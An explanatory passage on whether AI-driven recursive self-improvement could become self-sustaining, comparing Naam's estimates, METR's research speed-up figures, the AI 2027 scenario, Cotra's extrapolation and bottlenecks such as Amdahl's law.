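Naam's case draws on internal data from OpenAI showing that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row would succeed in 22% of attempts, assuming errors are independent and it cannot recover from them. Naam thinks autonomous self-improvement will probably arrive eventually, but he expects diminishing returns to keep it from running away unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

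The strength of a loop like this depends on how much more research better AI can do, multiplied by how much that research improves AI, so errors in the two estimates also multiply. If Naam had underestimated each effect by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. The second effect may be harder to estimate because the returns to research are uncertain. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

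METR's later findings imply a stronger loop. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI supplies 0.8 out of every 2 units of progress, or 40%. In the same feedback model, that share is the strength of the loop. The table shows the share for other speed-ups, with AI still accounting for 80% of the increase.

| Speed-up | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
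|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, METR's low figure | 0.18 | 5.4x |
| 1.4x, Ord's reading | 0.23 | 4.4x |
| 2x, METR's best guess | 0.40 | 2.5x |
| 3x, METR's high figure | 0.53 | 1.9x |

The low end of METR's range gives a result close to Naam's. At METR's best guess, the loop would still be too weak to sustain itself, but by a much smaller margin. These figures may be too high, because some of the speed-up could be a one-time benefit of adopting new tools, which would fade as discoveries became harder. They also describe a single point in time, and the loop seems to be getting stronger, as METR's Parker Whitfill, Tom Cunningham and others judged in July in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

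The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the loop to strengthen quickly. In the scenario, AI doesn't double the pace of research until early 2027, so METR's estimate would put Anthropic a few months ahead of the scenario. Naam reports that the group thinks reality is tracking the scenario more closely than its own members expected. He rejects this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because agents' horizons on real research are much shorter than those in the scenario. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since people can get a large speed-up from agents they have to correct several times a day, but the scenario's later stages require agents that can work without human correction.

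Cotra's most aggressive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Such a date is possible if each two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, takes half as long as the last. If the most recent step took 12 months, the next ones would take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and all of them together would fit into 12 months. But going from twice the old pace to four times would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as before AI. That would take 49 times as much labour as before AI, compared with 9 times for the first doubling. With the lower weight for labour, the first doubling would take 27 times as much and the second 343 times. Faster growth in compute would reduce these figures.

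METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its view changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident that it has found every bottleneck. The finding applies only to a company whose compute is still growing.

Brinsa notes that this acceleration was Dario Amodei's first concern in his September essay calling for a slowdown, where he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Extrapolating from Anthropic's index, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the remaining work could still limit progress. If people had to do the last 10% at their present speed, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold.

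Anthropic's scenarios include one in which progress follows an S-curve, or shortages of energy and chips slow it. The Decoder reports that the company considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. That is weak evidence against an S-curve, which flattens very little early on.
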